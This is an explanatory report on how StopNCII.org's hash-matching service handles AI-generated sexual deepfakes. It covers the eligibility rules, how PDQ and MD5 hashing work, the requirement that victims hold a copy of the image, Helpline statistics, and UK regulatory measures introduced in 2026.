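# StopNCII.org and AI-generated sexual deepfakes

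## What StopNCII.org is and which AI-made images it accepts

StopNCII.org is a free website that adults can use to stop intimate images of themselves from spreading on online platforms. It accepts fake images made with AI on the same terms as real photographs. NCII stands for "non-consensual intimate image", which means a nude, semi-nude or sexual image of someone that another person shares, or threatens to share, without their consent. South West Grid for Learning (SWGfL), a British charity, runs the site through its Revenge Porn Helpline, a support service for UK adults that dates from 2015.

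When someone uses StopNCII.org, their own phone or computer computes a hash of the image or video, a short code that serves as the file's fingerprint. SWGfL then passes the hash to participating companies, which look for matching files on their platforms. The image or video itself stays with the user.

### Origin and user steps

StopNCII.org grew out of a pilot that Meta began in 2018, in which people reported intimate images to trained Meta staff, who reviewed them, according to Meta's *NCII pilot history*. StopNCII.org replaced the pilot in December 2021, according to SWGfL's *StopNCII.org*. It moved the hashing onto the user's device, so people no longer had to show their images to strangers. Antigone Davis (2021) counted more than 50 non-governmental organisations as partners in Meta's launch announcement, *Strengthening Our Efforts Against the Spread of Non-Consensual Intimate Images*.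 Meta supplied money and technical expertise, and its own platforms, Facebook and Instagram, were the only ones participating at the start, according to the Revenge Porn Helpline's *StopNCII.org has launched* (2021).

The service has since grown. At a House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee hearing on 6 November 2024, SWGfL's chief executive David Wright put the totals at 12 platforms and more than 970,000 hashes (transcript published as *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse*, 2024).

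A user first answers questions about age and who appears in the image. If their answers qualify, they select up to 20 photos or videos, and their device computes a hash for each. They then choose a password, which SWGfL elsewhere calls a PIN, and confirm on the *Create Your Case* form that they are the person in the images and were over 18 when the images were taken. After submitting the form, they receive a case number.

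With the case number and PIN, the user can check on the case or withdraw it. SWGfL warns in *How StopNCII.org Works* that it cannot recover either one, because it keeps no record linking a case to a person. It doesn't ask for a name or phone number, and the user needs to give an email address only to receive the case number by email. The service's *FAQ* says the user may delete the image once the hash exists.

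When a participating company finds a match on its platform, it reviews the image and takes it down if it breaks the company's own policy. Users are therefore not promised removal.

### Synthetic intimate images and nudify tools

A synthetic intimate image, popularly called a sexual deepfake, is an intimate image of a real, identifiable person that somebody has made or altered with AI. SWGfL's *Synthetic Media*, an advice page for adults, gives two examples: using AI to put a person's face on someone else's nude body, and using it to alter a photo of a clothed person so that they appear nude.

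The second kind usually comes from a nudify tool, which is an app, website, bot or model feature that turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. The nude body is invented, because the camera never recorded what was under the clothes. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* explains that the underlying models learn from an enormous number of existing photos of nude bodies and generate a body to fit the face and outline in the picture.

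Rochman (2025) cites 2023 research that put sexual content at as much as 98% of deepfake videos online, though she presumes that some of it is consensual.

A sexual deepfake can be made from nothing more than a profile photo, whereas a leak involves a real intimate image, which the victim often took or sent to somebody, although some victims learn only later that a person filmed them in secret. The maker of a deepfake may never have met the victim and may have no wish to confront her. The charity SWGfL notes in *Responding to AI misuse and “Undressing” Images on Social Media* that some perpetrators create these images for personal use and share them among peers, so the people targeted often do not know the images exist.

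The Helpline's figures roughly fit that picture. Its manager, Sophie Mortimer, told the Women and Equalities Committee that 53% of the women who had reported synthetic content did not know the perpetrator. In *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, Mortimer reports that among women who came to the Helpline in 2025 about any kind of intimate image abuse, 53.2% of perpetrators were current or former partners. The two figures cover different periods, and there are few synthetic cases. The Helpline took 63 reports of shared synthetic images in 2025, up from 58 the year before. Mortimer thinks the true number is much higher, because people cannot report images they have never seen. This also limits StopNCII.org, because a victim can hash only an image she has access to.

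### The eligibility rules

In its *FAQ* answer about deepfakes, SWGfL says a person may hash a synthetic image if it shows them nude or semi-nude and they have access to it. SWGfL adds, "We include these images in the definition of NCII." The same conditions, along with the age limit, apply to any other picture. SWGfL words them slightly differently in the *FAQ*, the form that users fill in, and the site's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*.

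| Condition | *FAQ* | *Create Your Case* | *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The image is of you | The image depicts you | You are the person in it |
| Access | You have access to it | Not listed, but you must select the file | You still possess it |
| Content | Nude or sexual | Nude, semi-nude or a sexual act | Nude, semi-nude or a sexual act |
| Age | Over 18 in the image | Over 18 in the image | 18 or older in the image, and an adult now |

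Most of these differences are harmless. For instance, the form does not mention access to the image, but this has no practical effect because the browser cannot hash a file the user does not have.

The form has one rule specific to AI. SWGfL accepts "synthetic, fake, or generated" intimate images but refuses the original pictures used to make them. A woman who finds a fake nude based on her holiday photo must therefore hash the fake, not the holiday photo. SWGfL gives no reason on the form, but a likely one is that the holiday photo is not intimate, so its hash would only help platforms find innocent copies of it.

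Wright also told MPs on the Women and Equalities Committee that StopNCII.org "does not distinguish between whether an image is synthetic or genuine." Doing so would be hard, because nobody at SWGfL sees the picture. His statement covers which images the service accepts, not what a platform decides when it reviews a match. SWGfL has complained that AI-made sexual images of adults are "frequently deemed legal", and that platforms' responses can be slow or inconsistent as a result.

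Just before Wright spoke, Mortimer had described a case that depended on whether a fake image can be "of" a real person. Someone was harassing a woman by sending her synthetic intimate images of herself. According to Mortimer, when she went to the police, they told her, "That's not you; that's someone who looks like you." She replied that it was her face, and her husband agreed that it was her. The police still said the offence did not apply because the image was not actually her, which Mortimer said left her with nowhere to go.

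She could have used StopNCII.org, and Wright cited her case as one where a victim could create hashes. She had the images because her harasser had sent them to her. She would have had to declare on the form that she was the person shown, but she would not have had to persuade an officer first. A moderator at a participating platform might still have had to judge the picture later, but only after a match, and under the platform's policy rather than the criminal law.

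### Cases at the edge of the rules

People whose faces have been swapped into sexual images can use StopNCII.org, because SWGfL treats them as victims even though the naked body is someone else's. The charity's advice to adults gives face swaps as its first example of synthetic sexual content, and SWGfL wrote in *White House Calls for Tech Industry to Combat Synthetic Sexual Content* (May 2024) that people whose likeness appears in such images can create a case. The definition used by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a US organisation, also covers face swaps, because what counts is whether the manipulated picture *seems* to show the person naked, partly naked or in a sexual act.

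It is much less clear whether the person whose body was used may also hash the image, though she has a grievance too. 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind* points out that every such deepfake involves at least two people, one impersonated and one whose face the software has erased. ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) describes the same harm to people who make adult content for a living.

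The *FAQ* has no entry on a woman whose body appears in a deepfake with someone else's face. In its entry on images of several people, SWGfL allows anyone who is in an intimate image to hash it if somebody shares it without their consent, "regardless of who else is in the image". Read literally, that includes her. But SWGfL also refuses "commercial or professional images", which could exclude a body taken from an adult film. SWGfL seems to have meant the original film rather than a forgery made from it, but the wording is unclear. A moderator who opens the match will also see another woman's face. The body's owner could therefore truthfully declare that she is in the picture, but it is uncertain what a platform would then do. The question should come up less often with nudify tools, whose output draws on many people's photos and may not show any one person's body.

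SWGfL's *FAQ* defines "intimate" images to include those of people in underwear, and the *Create Your Case* form uses "semi-nude" for someone whose genitals or breasts are "covered by underwear". An AI edit that strips a dressed person down to their underwear therefore qualifies.

Neither text mentions bikinis, but it seems reasonable to infer that a person edited into one without consent could submit the image, since a bikini covers about as much as underwear. The case would probably be stronger if the edit also added a sexual pose, because the *FAQ* lists sexual poses as intimate. The platform's review is again the step most likely to fail, because ordinary beach photos are common on social media and a moderator may not see what is wrong with this one.

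The strictest condition is that the person must be at least 18 in the image. StopNCII.org does not accept an image of someone at 17, even if that person is now 40 and submits it themselves. SWGfL directs them to Take It Down, a sister service for images of under-18s. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs it in the United States, using technology that SWGfL handed over in 2022. Wright told the Women and Equalities Committee that the services are separate because of the law on child sexual abuse material, which platforms must report when they detect it. Each site first asks about age and redirects people to the other if necessary.

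AI complicates this, because a fake can be much newer than the photo behind it. Suppose somebody uses a nudify tool on a 25-year-old woman's school photo, taken when she was 17. The declaration on the form refers to her age when the image was "taken", which is unclear for an AI-generated image. But the picture shows her at 17, and the *FAQ* refers to her age in the image, so Take It Down seems to be the right place for it. NCMEC counts nudify images of children among the harmful uses of generative AI that it deals with. Fakes of people who are still under 18 are also a substantial problem. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* reports that hundreds of young people in Britain who reported nude or sexual imagery of themselves said it was faked or manipulated.

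Some images do serious harm without any nudity. Mortimer gives the example of a woman who normally wears a hijab photographed without it. End Violence Against Women, a UK coalition, adds the example of a photo of someone with an arm around another person. The Helpline received 39 reports about culturally sensitive images in 2025, up from 35. Mortimer told the Women and Equalities Committee that such images can lead to potentially life-threatening honour-based abuse.

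StopNCII.org does not accept these images. The *FAQ* says that a hash must meet the ordinary criteria, and it refers people to partner organisations in their own country. This is somewhat at odds with Wright's evidence. He criticised Pinterest, which had declined to join on the ground that it already had good filters for sexually explicit material, and objected that the abuse is not necessarily about explicit content. His own service's rules set much the same limit. They would presumably also exclude an AI edit that removes the headscarf from a woman in an ordinary portrait, since the result is neither nude nor sexual, however dangerous it may be to her.

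## How hash matching works on a synthetic image

Suppose a man uses a nudify tool to make a fake nude from a woman's holiday photo, then sends it to her. She saves the picture and can submit it to StopNCII.org because it meets the conditions above.

### From her phone to the platforms

StopNCII.org hashes still images with two algorithms, PDQ and PhotoDNA, according to the *FAQ*. PDQ comes from Facebook, now Meta, which made the code public in 2019, as Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains. Microsoft created PhotoDNA about ten years earlier to find images of child sexual abuse. Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, told the Women and Equalities Committee in November 2024 that the company had since adapted PhotoDNA to run on a personal device.

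PDQ and PhotoDNA both produce perceptual hashes, which change only a little when the picture changes a little. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues, 2024) found that such hashes can leak information about the picture. It recommends private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would reveal to platforms only the hashes matching files they already hold. The paper's case study was Take It Down, but its tests covered both algorithms.

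SWGfL adds the woman's hash to a list that it shares with participating platforms, including any that join later. If she withdraws her case, a platform that already has the hash may keep using it. Each platform computes hashes of the images on its own service and compares them with the list. A platform that checks images at upload can block the picture before anyone sees it, as Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* points out. The checks continue after upload, according to *How StopNCII.org Works*.

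A match only triggers a review by the platform, although one answer in the *FAQ* implies that platforms remove every matching image. Wright told the Women and Equalities Committee that the review follows the platform's "normal moderation processes, whether automated or human".

A reviewer cannot tell from a nude picture of an adult whether she consented to it. A StopNCII.org hash helps because somebody has declared that she is the person shown and wants the picture blocked. Gregoire said Microsoft treats the hash as a report of non-consent, though it still guards against hashes of things that are not intimate images. Google had not joined at the time, and its director of government affairs, Gail Kent, told the Women and Equalities Committee that Google could not tell from a hash whether the image was NCII and wanted more context. Gregoire said Microsoft aims to review reports within hours.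 It can hide a picture on LinkedIn during the review, but not in a search index.

If the reviewer decides that the picture is NCII, the platform removes it and adds a tag to the hash. SWGfL calls the tagged hash a verified hash. The tag goes back into the shared system, so other platforms know that someone has confirmed a matching image as NCII. The tag does not show whether the image is fake.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, defines a verified hash more narrowly in its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services*. A hash counts as verified only if someone determined that the content was intimate image abuse before the hash entered the database. A hash submitted directly by a victim would not qualify, and under Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, platforms would probably need people to check more of its matches.

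Platforms may also start to supply hashes. In SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), Meta's head of women's safety, Cindy Southworth, said the company would soon share hashes of NCII it had removed from its own apps. Someone at Meta would presumably have reviewed those images before the company shared their hashes.

### What PDQ compares

PDQ reduces a picture to its broad pattern of light and dark. The steps described here come from the documentation for one version of the software on pkg.go.dev, a directory of code packages. PDQ first shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to greyscale, then smooths it and reduces it to a 64 by 64 grid. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a sum of wave patterns running from broad to fine, and keeps only the 256 broadest. For each of these patterns, PDQ records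 a 1 if its strength is above the median and a 0 if it is below.

The result is a 256-bit hash, which can be written as 64 hexadecimal characters, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of Facebook's algorithms. To compare two hashes, a platform counts the bits that differ, known as the Hamming distance. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average, because each bit has a roughly even chance of matching. PDQ's documentation, quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two pictures as a match when the distance is 31 or less.

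The table shows how this works with 16 invented bits in place of the full 256.

| Picture | Bits | Differences from her fake | Same rate over 256 bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her fake | 1011 0010 0110 1001 | 0 | 0 | Match |
| A recompressed copy | 1011 0010 0111 1001 | 1 | 16 | Match |
| An unrelated photo | 0010 1011 1100 1010 | 8 | 128 | No match |

PhotoDNA serves the same purpose, but its hash is a longer series of numbers between 0 and 255, so platforms measure the distance between hashes differently. PDQ is open source, but PhotoDNA is proprietary, as Hawkes and colleagues note, so SWGfL's description of its algorithms as open source is only partly correct.

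These calculations don't depend on how the image was made. A fake has a pattern of light and dark just as a photograph does, so StopNCII.org can match it without anyone establishing that AI made it.

A deepfake detector, by contrast, estimates from traces in a picture whether software generated it. A good detector could flag a fake that nobody had reported, which hash matching cannot do. But it would also flag harmless AI art but not a real leaked photo, and its makers would have to update it for each new image generator. Hash matching avoids those problems because it finds only pictures that closely resemble one already on the list.

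PDQ also does not analyze what a picture shows. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* reproduces a Facebook chart that arranges methods of comparing images by depth. The shallowest methods find only files with exactly the same bits. PDQ and PhotoDNA come next, labelled "syntactic", and machine-learning methods that compare meaning are the deepest. PDQ cannot connect two quite different fakes of the same woman, even if they mean the same thing to anyone who knows her.

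Victims sometimes also need a detector to show that an image is synthetic. Sophie Mortimer told the Women and Equalities Committee that platforms should identify and flag synthetic content, because people will not necessarily believe a woman who insists that a picture is not really her. A hash match may get the picture taken down, but it does not show that the picture was fake.

### Edited copies and video

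Wright told the Women and Equalities Committee that perceptual hashing has "a degree of tolerance" for changes to an image. But in the *FAQ*, SWGfL describes the technology as detecting "exact matches" and warns that the original hash may not match an image after someone crops it or adds a filter. The user then has to hash the new version separately.

Both statements fit the way PDQ works. Resizing or recompressing a picture mostly affects fine detail, which PDQ discards. Cropping shifts everything in the frame, which changes the broad pattern that PDQ keeps. Whether a particular edit stays within 31 bits depends on the picture, and the *FAQ* gives no figure for how much a picture can change and still match. This is probably also why SWGfL, which accepts screenshots, asks users to remove any border around the picture without cutting into the picture itself.

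For video, StopNCII.org uses MD5, a cryptographic hash that changes completely when any part of the file changes, so it can match only exact copies of a file. Wright told the Women and Equalities Committee that changing one pixel produces a different hash.

Software often re-encodes video, for example to make a file small enough to send. The re-encoded deepfake looks the same to a viewer, but it is a new file with a new MD5 hash, so the old hash no longer matches it. This can happen without anyone trying to avoid detection. The clip that a victim saves from a messaging app may already differ from the one on the perpetrator's computer. Wright advises hashing every version of a video that the victim has. The *FAQ* also suggests hashing a few screenshots, since a video usually has a still picture as its thumbnail. That gives platforms a chance of catching the thumbnail, though not the video.

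Facebook released a perceptual hashing algorithm for video, TMK+PDQF, together with PDQ. SWGfL does not explain in the *FAQ* why it uses MD5 instead. It may be because the hashing has to run in the user's browser, which already fails on some large video files. For now, deepfake videos are much harder to track than deepfake pictures. Ofcom seems prepared to accept this limitation, since its draft code for search services allows cryptographic matching of video where a provider's hash list does not support perceptual matching.

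### Twenty fakes from one holiday photo

A nudify tool can produce a new picture each time someone runs it. Suppose the man made 20 different fakes from the same holiday photo and sent the woman only one. Her hash of that fake could help a participating platform detect copies of it, but may not match the other 19.

| What someone uploads | Would her hash catch it? |
|---|---|
| An identical copy of the fake she has | Yes |
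| The same fake, resized or recompressed | Very likely |
| The same fake, cropped or with a filter | Perhaps |
| One of the other 19 fakes | Only if it happens to look almost the same |
| A video made from the fake she has | No |
| The clothed holiday photo | Probably not, and a reviewer should leave it up |

It is harder to predict whether her hash would match the other 19 fakes, which all show her face and perhaps the same stretch of beach. If the tool changed only the area her clothes covered and drew much the same body each time, some of their hashes might fall within 31 bits of hers. If it also changed her pose or the background, the distances would be much larger. Researchers have tested perceptual hashes on unrelated pictures and on ordinary edits of a single picture, but there seem to be no published measurements for several fakes generated from one photo. Until there are, she would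 do best to assume that her hash protects her against only one of the fakes.

A platform could loosen its matching threshold, accepting larger distances between hashes, to catch more of the fakes. It would then tend to catch more copies of the innocent holiday photo, because whatever makes the fakes resemble one another (the face, the beach, the framing) also makes them resemble the original. It would also tend to catch more unrelated pictures, and its reviewers would have to sort out all of these false matches.

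SWGfL does not accept the original pictures, so the holiday photo's hash cannot be submitted in place of hashes of all 20 fakes made from it. The photo's hash would mostly match innocent copies anyway, and whether it matched any of the fakes would depend on the same unmeasured distances.

Accepting clothed photos would also make the list easier to misuse, because nobody at SWGfL sees what a user has hashed. Someone could submit an ordinary news photo to try to suppress it. Platforms already worry about similar abuse of their own reporting systems. Gregoire told the Women and Equalities Committee that on average 50% to 60% of the content users report to Microsoft is "unactionable", and that some reports come from bots trying to bury a real event.

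If the woman later obtains more of the fakes, she can hash those too, but she has to open a new case for them.

### What the usage figures count

None of the totals that SWGfL has published separates synthetic images from real ones. The figures below cover both together.

In November 2024, Wright reported 970,000 hashes to the Women and Equalities Committee. They had built up over nearly three years, during which the service recorded about 22,000 matches. The hashes represent files, not people, and someone who follows Wright's advice may hash several versions of one video. The service records a match when a platform reports that it has found a matching image and judged it to be NCII.

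The matches come to a little over 2% of the hashes, but this is not a success rate. Many people use the service because someone has threatened to share an image, and if nobody posts it, there is nothing to match. Other images circulate only on sites that do not take part. It is also unclear whether repeated uploads of one image count once or several times.

At the same hearing, Gregoire gave a much larger figure for Microsoft alone, saying Bing had used the hashes to remove more than 350,000 images from its search index in six months. It is very unlikely that the two totals measure the same thing. Bing most likely counts every copy it removes, and a single image can have many copies across the web. Kent told the Women and Equalities Committee that 90% of the NCII reported to Google has duplicates, usually about 30. Microsoft was also still working out what information to send back to StopNCII.org,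 so many of Bing's removals may be missing from the 22,000. An image removed from Bing's results remains on the website that hosts it.

By November 2025, SWGfL was reporting that people were using the service to protect 2 million images, 97% more than in 2024, across more than 785,000 cases (about two and a half images per case). "Protect" appears to mean that users had hashed the images, not that platforms had found or removed them. The 97% rise supports this reading, because it implies a total of roughly a million in 2024, close to Wright's count of hashes.

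There does not seem to be a newer total. In September 2026, SWGfL's *Preventing and Responding to Intimate Image Abuse* gave removal figures only for the Revenge Porn Helpline, whose staff report images directly to websites. The "over 300,000" removed images on StopNCII.org's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, also result from the Helpline's work, although a visitor could easily mistake them for hash matches.

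Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) concludes that the evidence suggests hash matching is effective at detecting intimate images shared without consent. That conclusion covers such images in general. SWGfL could not use its list to work out a separate figure for fakes, because a hash does not record how the image was made. Platform reviewers could count fakes when they open matches, but they would first have to tell a convincing fake from a photograph.

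## Why the victim must hold a copy, and whom that leaves out

StopNCII.org can help fewer of the people in fakes than of those in real photographs, because many never get hold of a copy. The argument has four steps:

1. StopNCII.org can help block an image only if somebody has submitted its hash.
2. Nobody can compute a hash without the image file.
3. Only the person in the image may submit the hash.
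4. The person in a synthetic intimate image has often never had the file.

If all four hold, many synthetic images are out of the service's reach, however many platforms join.

The technology requires a hash, which must be computed from a file. But SWGfL accepts a screenshot in place of the original, so a woman who can see a fake on her screen can usually hash it.

SWGfL chose to accept submissions only from the person in the image. The public site's *FAQ* says that people can't submit for someone else, and asks them to encourage that person to start the process themselves. SWGfL has begun to relax the rule outside the public site. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), a study of how seven large online services handle NCII reports, notes that StopNCII.org also takes verified hashes from platforms and from charities in a pilot scheme.

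Whether the victim has the file depends on the kind of abuse. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) explains that with AI, a perpetrator no longer needs a recording of her. A woman who once sent a nude photo to a boyfriend may well still have it, and can hash it if he threatens to post it. But if a colleague put her profile picture through a nudify tool, she has only the profile picture. SWGfL acknowledges that people in this position often don't know about the fake.

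Harlan and colleagues write that StopNCII.org "can only hash media that survivors can access and submit", and that it cannot help people find images they suspect exist. Crockett is a consultant to StopNCII.org, and its team checked this part of the paper before publication, so SWGfL presumably agrees.

### What the rule protects

The victim already has the file, so she can hash it on her own device. A service that searched for images of her would need a way to recognize her, so she would have to hand over photos or face data.

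The rule that only the person depicted may submit hashes is mainly about consent. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) contrasts adult images with those of children. Any sexually explicit picture of a child is illegal, so the authorities can build databases of known images without asking whether anyone consented. With adults, somebody has to say that the picture is non-consensual. If SWGfL let people submit hashes of images of others, a person who disapproved of a performer could try to get her work blocked.

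It may also be unclear who a synthetic image depicts. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because people disagree about how closely a generated image resembles a given person. SWGfL avoids having to decide by relying on the woman's own declaration.

SWGfL does not check the declaration, so a stranger who has the file can tick the same boxes. The rule probably turns away more friends who answer honestly than people who are willing to lie. The only safeguard against a false declaration is the platform's review after a match.

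Other reporting systems are less strict. Google accepts removal requests from someone representing the victim, and Meta counts a report from a representative as evidence of non-consent, according to Harlan and colleagues. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey in ten countries, suggests that platforms consider taking reports from other people too, but notes that abuse might make such a policy impractical. SWGfL has more reason to be strict because nobody can examine the picture behind a hash until a match turns up, while a moderator can look at a reported post immediately.

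### What the Helpline's cases show

Sophie Mortimer told the Women and Equalities Committee that the Revenge Porn Helpline's synthetic cases rose 400% between 2017 and 2024. That is a fivefold increase from a very low base. The helpline received 58 reports of shared synthetic images in 2024, which implies about a dozen in 2017 if both figures count the same thing. It received 63 in 2025, equal to about 1.4% of its 4,390 direct contacts by phone and email that year, according to Mortimer.

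Women made up 72% of the synthetic cases Mortimer described to MPs. Of those women, 53% did not know the perpetrator and 44% said he was a man they knew. Among women who came to the Helpline in 2025 about any kind of intimate image abuse, only 9.6% of perpetrators were unknown people. The gap is large, but Mortimer did not say how many women the synthetic percentages cover. If they cover a single year, the number may be only about 40.

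Mortimer attributes this to what the Helpline calls "collector culture", in which some people make, keep and swap these images, often without meaning to hurt a particular woman. The Helpline had already seen the same behaviour with real images. In the 2025 annual report, Mortimer adds that makers of synthetic images seek sexual gratification, but also want their peers' approval and want to produce the "best" content.

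*It Takes a Forum* (2026) analysed 282,154 posts on 4chan and 78,308 submissions on Reddit, and found communities whose members play distinct roles in producing synthetic images. Much of the activity is short-lived, so a post may disappear before the woman it depicts hears of it.

This matters for the copy requirement because a blackmailer has to tell the victim that an image exists, while a collector has good reason to keep it secret.

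A woman who does not know the perpetrator may still have the image, so the 53% does not measure how many people lack a copy. Surveys also cannot easily count people who are unaware of the abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* found similar overall rates of abuse for men and women, but warns that women may be less likely to find out, for instance when men share pictures privately to bond. SWGfL's "often" is therefore a judgement based on casework, though it is plausible.

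### Five situations

When a woman finds a fake of herself online, she can save or screenshot it and hash it immediately. The *FAQ* advises reporting it to the platform first, then adding it to StopNCII.org against future uploads. She may need to keep the link as well as the picture, because Reddit, for one, does not accept screenshots as evidence. Harlan and colleagues warn that searching for more copies can push the images higher in search results and recommendations, and that an abusive partner who has put spyware on her phone may see the searches. A perpetrator who notices that she is getting images removed can also generate and post new ones.

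StopNCII.org works best when a fake arrives with a threat, because the victim has the picture and can hash it before anybody posts it. David Wright told the Women and Equalities Committee that SWGfL created the service essentially for people under threat. The victim may have trouble keeping the picture if the sender uses disappearing messages in an app that blocks screenshots, a feature some companies have introduced to protect people who share intimate pictures. Her hash also won't stop him sending the fake to her family over an encrypted messaging service, which StopNCII.org does not cover, and he may have other versions that the hash doesn't match.

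The difference between fakes and real images is sharpest when the perpetrator describes the image but never shows it. The *FAQ* recommends that anyone facing a threat create a case, and a woman who took the original photos can do so without seeing what the perpetrator has, by hashing everything she ever sent him. A woman threatened with a fake has nothing to hash and can't tell whether the perpetrator is bluffing. Even if he is, he could make one within minutes from a single photo (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*).

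StopNCII.org's publicity does not make it obvious that victims need a copy of the image. Its explainer video includes the question "are you worried someone might share your intimate images?", and Harlan and colleagues want SWGfL to update such wording to explicitly cover AI-made images. For now, a woman without a copy can turn to the police, the Helpline or, outside the UK, one of the 122 partner organisations that SWGfL lists.

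If people are trading a fake in a private group, the victim probably doesn't know, and a hash might not help inside the group. Private channels such as email and direct messages made up 19.6% of the places where Helpline clients in 2025 said their images had been shared, according to Mortimer. That figure covers both real and synthetic images, and it is probably too low, because people are more likely to discover a public post. A group member who has second thoughts can't submit a hash for the victim. He would have to tell her and give her the picture. Her hash could then stop the fake from spreading to participating platforms if somebody later tries to post it publicly.

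The service can do nothing about a fake that nobody has made yet. A woman can hash a real nude photo years before anyone threatens her with it, but she can't take an equivalent precaution against a nudify tool, because SWGfL does not accept the clothed photo the tool would alter. Until someone makes the fake, only restrictions on the tools and their users can protect her.

### The survivors' criticism and Ofcom's reply

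In May 2026 Ofcom recommended that online services use hash matching against intimate image abuse. The STV News article *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* includes interviews with two women, Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope, whose former partners raped them while they were unconscious. Both say the men also took images of the abuse without their knowledge.

They called the recommendation a step forward but said it falls well short for women who may not know they are victims. Watts said she is in touch with many women who realise only later what happened to them and then feel they must start "trawling the internet for pictures of me". She thinks the sites and their moderators should be responsible for finding the images. The two women were speaking about recordings of real assaults, but deepfakes present the same difficulty because somebody else made the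 images and the victim never had a copy.

Jess Smith, Ofcom's principal for online safety, replied that under the recommendation "you need to report it once". She said every site in scope can then receive the hash, so victims do not have to trawl the internet.

Having to report an image only once would address a real complaint. The Helpline reported an average of 10.9 images for each woman in 2025, and Mortimer says copies on many adult sites have to be reported again and again. But it would not resolve Watts's objection, because a woman would still have to find an image before she could report it. She would also have to report each new image, and somebody with a nudify tool can keep making them. Sites have to cooperate as well, and Ofcom conceded to the interviewers that compliance is "not where we would want it to be".

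### Ways round the requirement

Smith's answer would be stronger if someone other than the victim could find or hash the image. Helplines already do part of this work. If a woman has a link but cannot face opening it, Revenge Porn Helpline staff can report the page for her, so she doesn't need a copy.

SWGfL is trying to extend this help abroad through the Global Clearing Centre, a pilot it runs with the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Global network of NGOs created to tackle online image abuse* (2025) reported its launch in December 2025. According to the Revenge Porn Helpline's *NCII Global Clearing Centre*, SWGfL trains non-governmental organisations to use the StopNCII.org system themselves, by matching hashes and sharing web addresses. A trained worker could presumably hash an image for a victim who has only a link. Somebody would still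 have to find the image first, and the worker would have to see it, which StopNCII.org's design otherwise avoids. There seem to be no published results yet.

Police sometimes hold images that the victim has never seen. Mortimer reports that the Helpline is exploring image hashing with police forces, partly so that victims need not share their pictures again. Officers could in principle also hash what they find on a suspect's devices. Mortimer told the Women and Equalities Committee about a man convicted of sharing a woman's intimate images, some of which he had obtained by voyeurism. The police rang the woman to say they had to return his devices with the images still on them. Hashing the images before returning the devices would have given her some protection.

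For synthetic images, officers would also have to identify the person in each picture, and they can fail at this, as when police told the woman that a fake of her merely looked like her. This approach would reach few victims anyway, since only 4% of people who contact the Helpline go on to report to the police.

*Closing the Gaps*, by the charity SWGfL, proposes that any platform that removes NCII should hash it and add the hash to StopNCII.org for other platforms to use. It calls this the only realistic safeguard against the speed and scale of synthetic images. Meta has said it will share hashes in this way. Under its policy, a vengeful caption or confirmation from police or the news media can count as evidence of non-consent, so a report from the victim is not always needed. The hash of a fake could therefore enter the shared list without the woman depicted knowing that the fake exists,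 provided somebody posts the image where Meta can see it.

However, sharing hashes can spread one platform's mistakes to the rest. Harlan and colleagues report that users appealed 894,000 of Meta's decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity in the last quarter of 2025, and that Meta restored 750,000 of the items. These were contested decisions about nudity in general, so they are weak evidence of how often Meta misjudges NCII. Still, they suggest that platforms should check a picture carefully before sharing its hash.

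Search engines can work from a link instead of a file. Google's Gail Kent told the Women and Equalities Committee that the company asks for the web address and the search terms that led to the image, then removes the image and its duplicates from its results. It also tries to keep explicit images out of similar searches for the person's name, and lowers the ranking of sites that repeatedly carry NCII. These last two measures might hide fakes the victim has never found. However, anyone with the link can still open the images.

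None of these methods lets a woman check whether fakes of her exist, but face-matching might. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* suggests exploring carefully designed tools that use facial recognition to find images victims are unaware of. The idea is reasonable because nudify tools usually keep the face, but it is uncertain how well matching would work on synthetic images. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* cites research in which people's judgements of identity differed from computed similarity scores. Such a tool would not be able to search private groups, and it could return pictures of lookalikes. A stalker could also use it to search for his victim unless the operator checked who was asking.

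Some companies already sell detection and takedown to victims. SWGfL's *Charging for NCII Takedown Services* objects to charging people at the point of harm, and to collecting facial data without clear privacy safeguards or evidence that the service works. It also warns that some of the AI tools may not be able to do what their sellers promise. SWGfL is not neutral, since it runs a free alternative, but customers have little way of telling whether a search that found nothing was thorough.

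Pornhub and OnlyFans instead use facial recognition on the uploader, to stop people posting explicit images in which they do not appear. This could block a fake even if the victim has no copy, does not know it exists and has given no one her facial data. The method suits sites where people post sexual images of themselves, but it would be much harder to apply on a general social network, where users constantly post pictures of other people.

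## Platform duties, bans on nudify tools and where StopNCII.org fits

The law or a company can act against a synthetic intimate image at five stages: when someone looks for a tool to make it, makes it, or uploads it, when other people search for it, and when the victim reports it. StopNCII.org works at the upload and search stages. In 2026, the UK introduced measures covering all five stages.

| Stage | Main UK measure | In force from |
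|---|---|---|
| Making the image | Offence of creating or requesting one without consent (England and Wales) | 6 February 2026 |
| Finding a tool | Offence of making or supplying a nudify tool | 29 June 2026 |
| Uploading and searching | Ofcom's recommendation that services use hash matching | 30 September 2026 |
| Removal after a report | 48-hour limit | 29 June 2026 |

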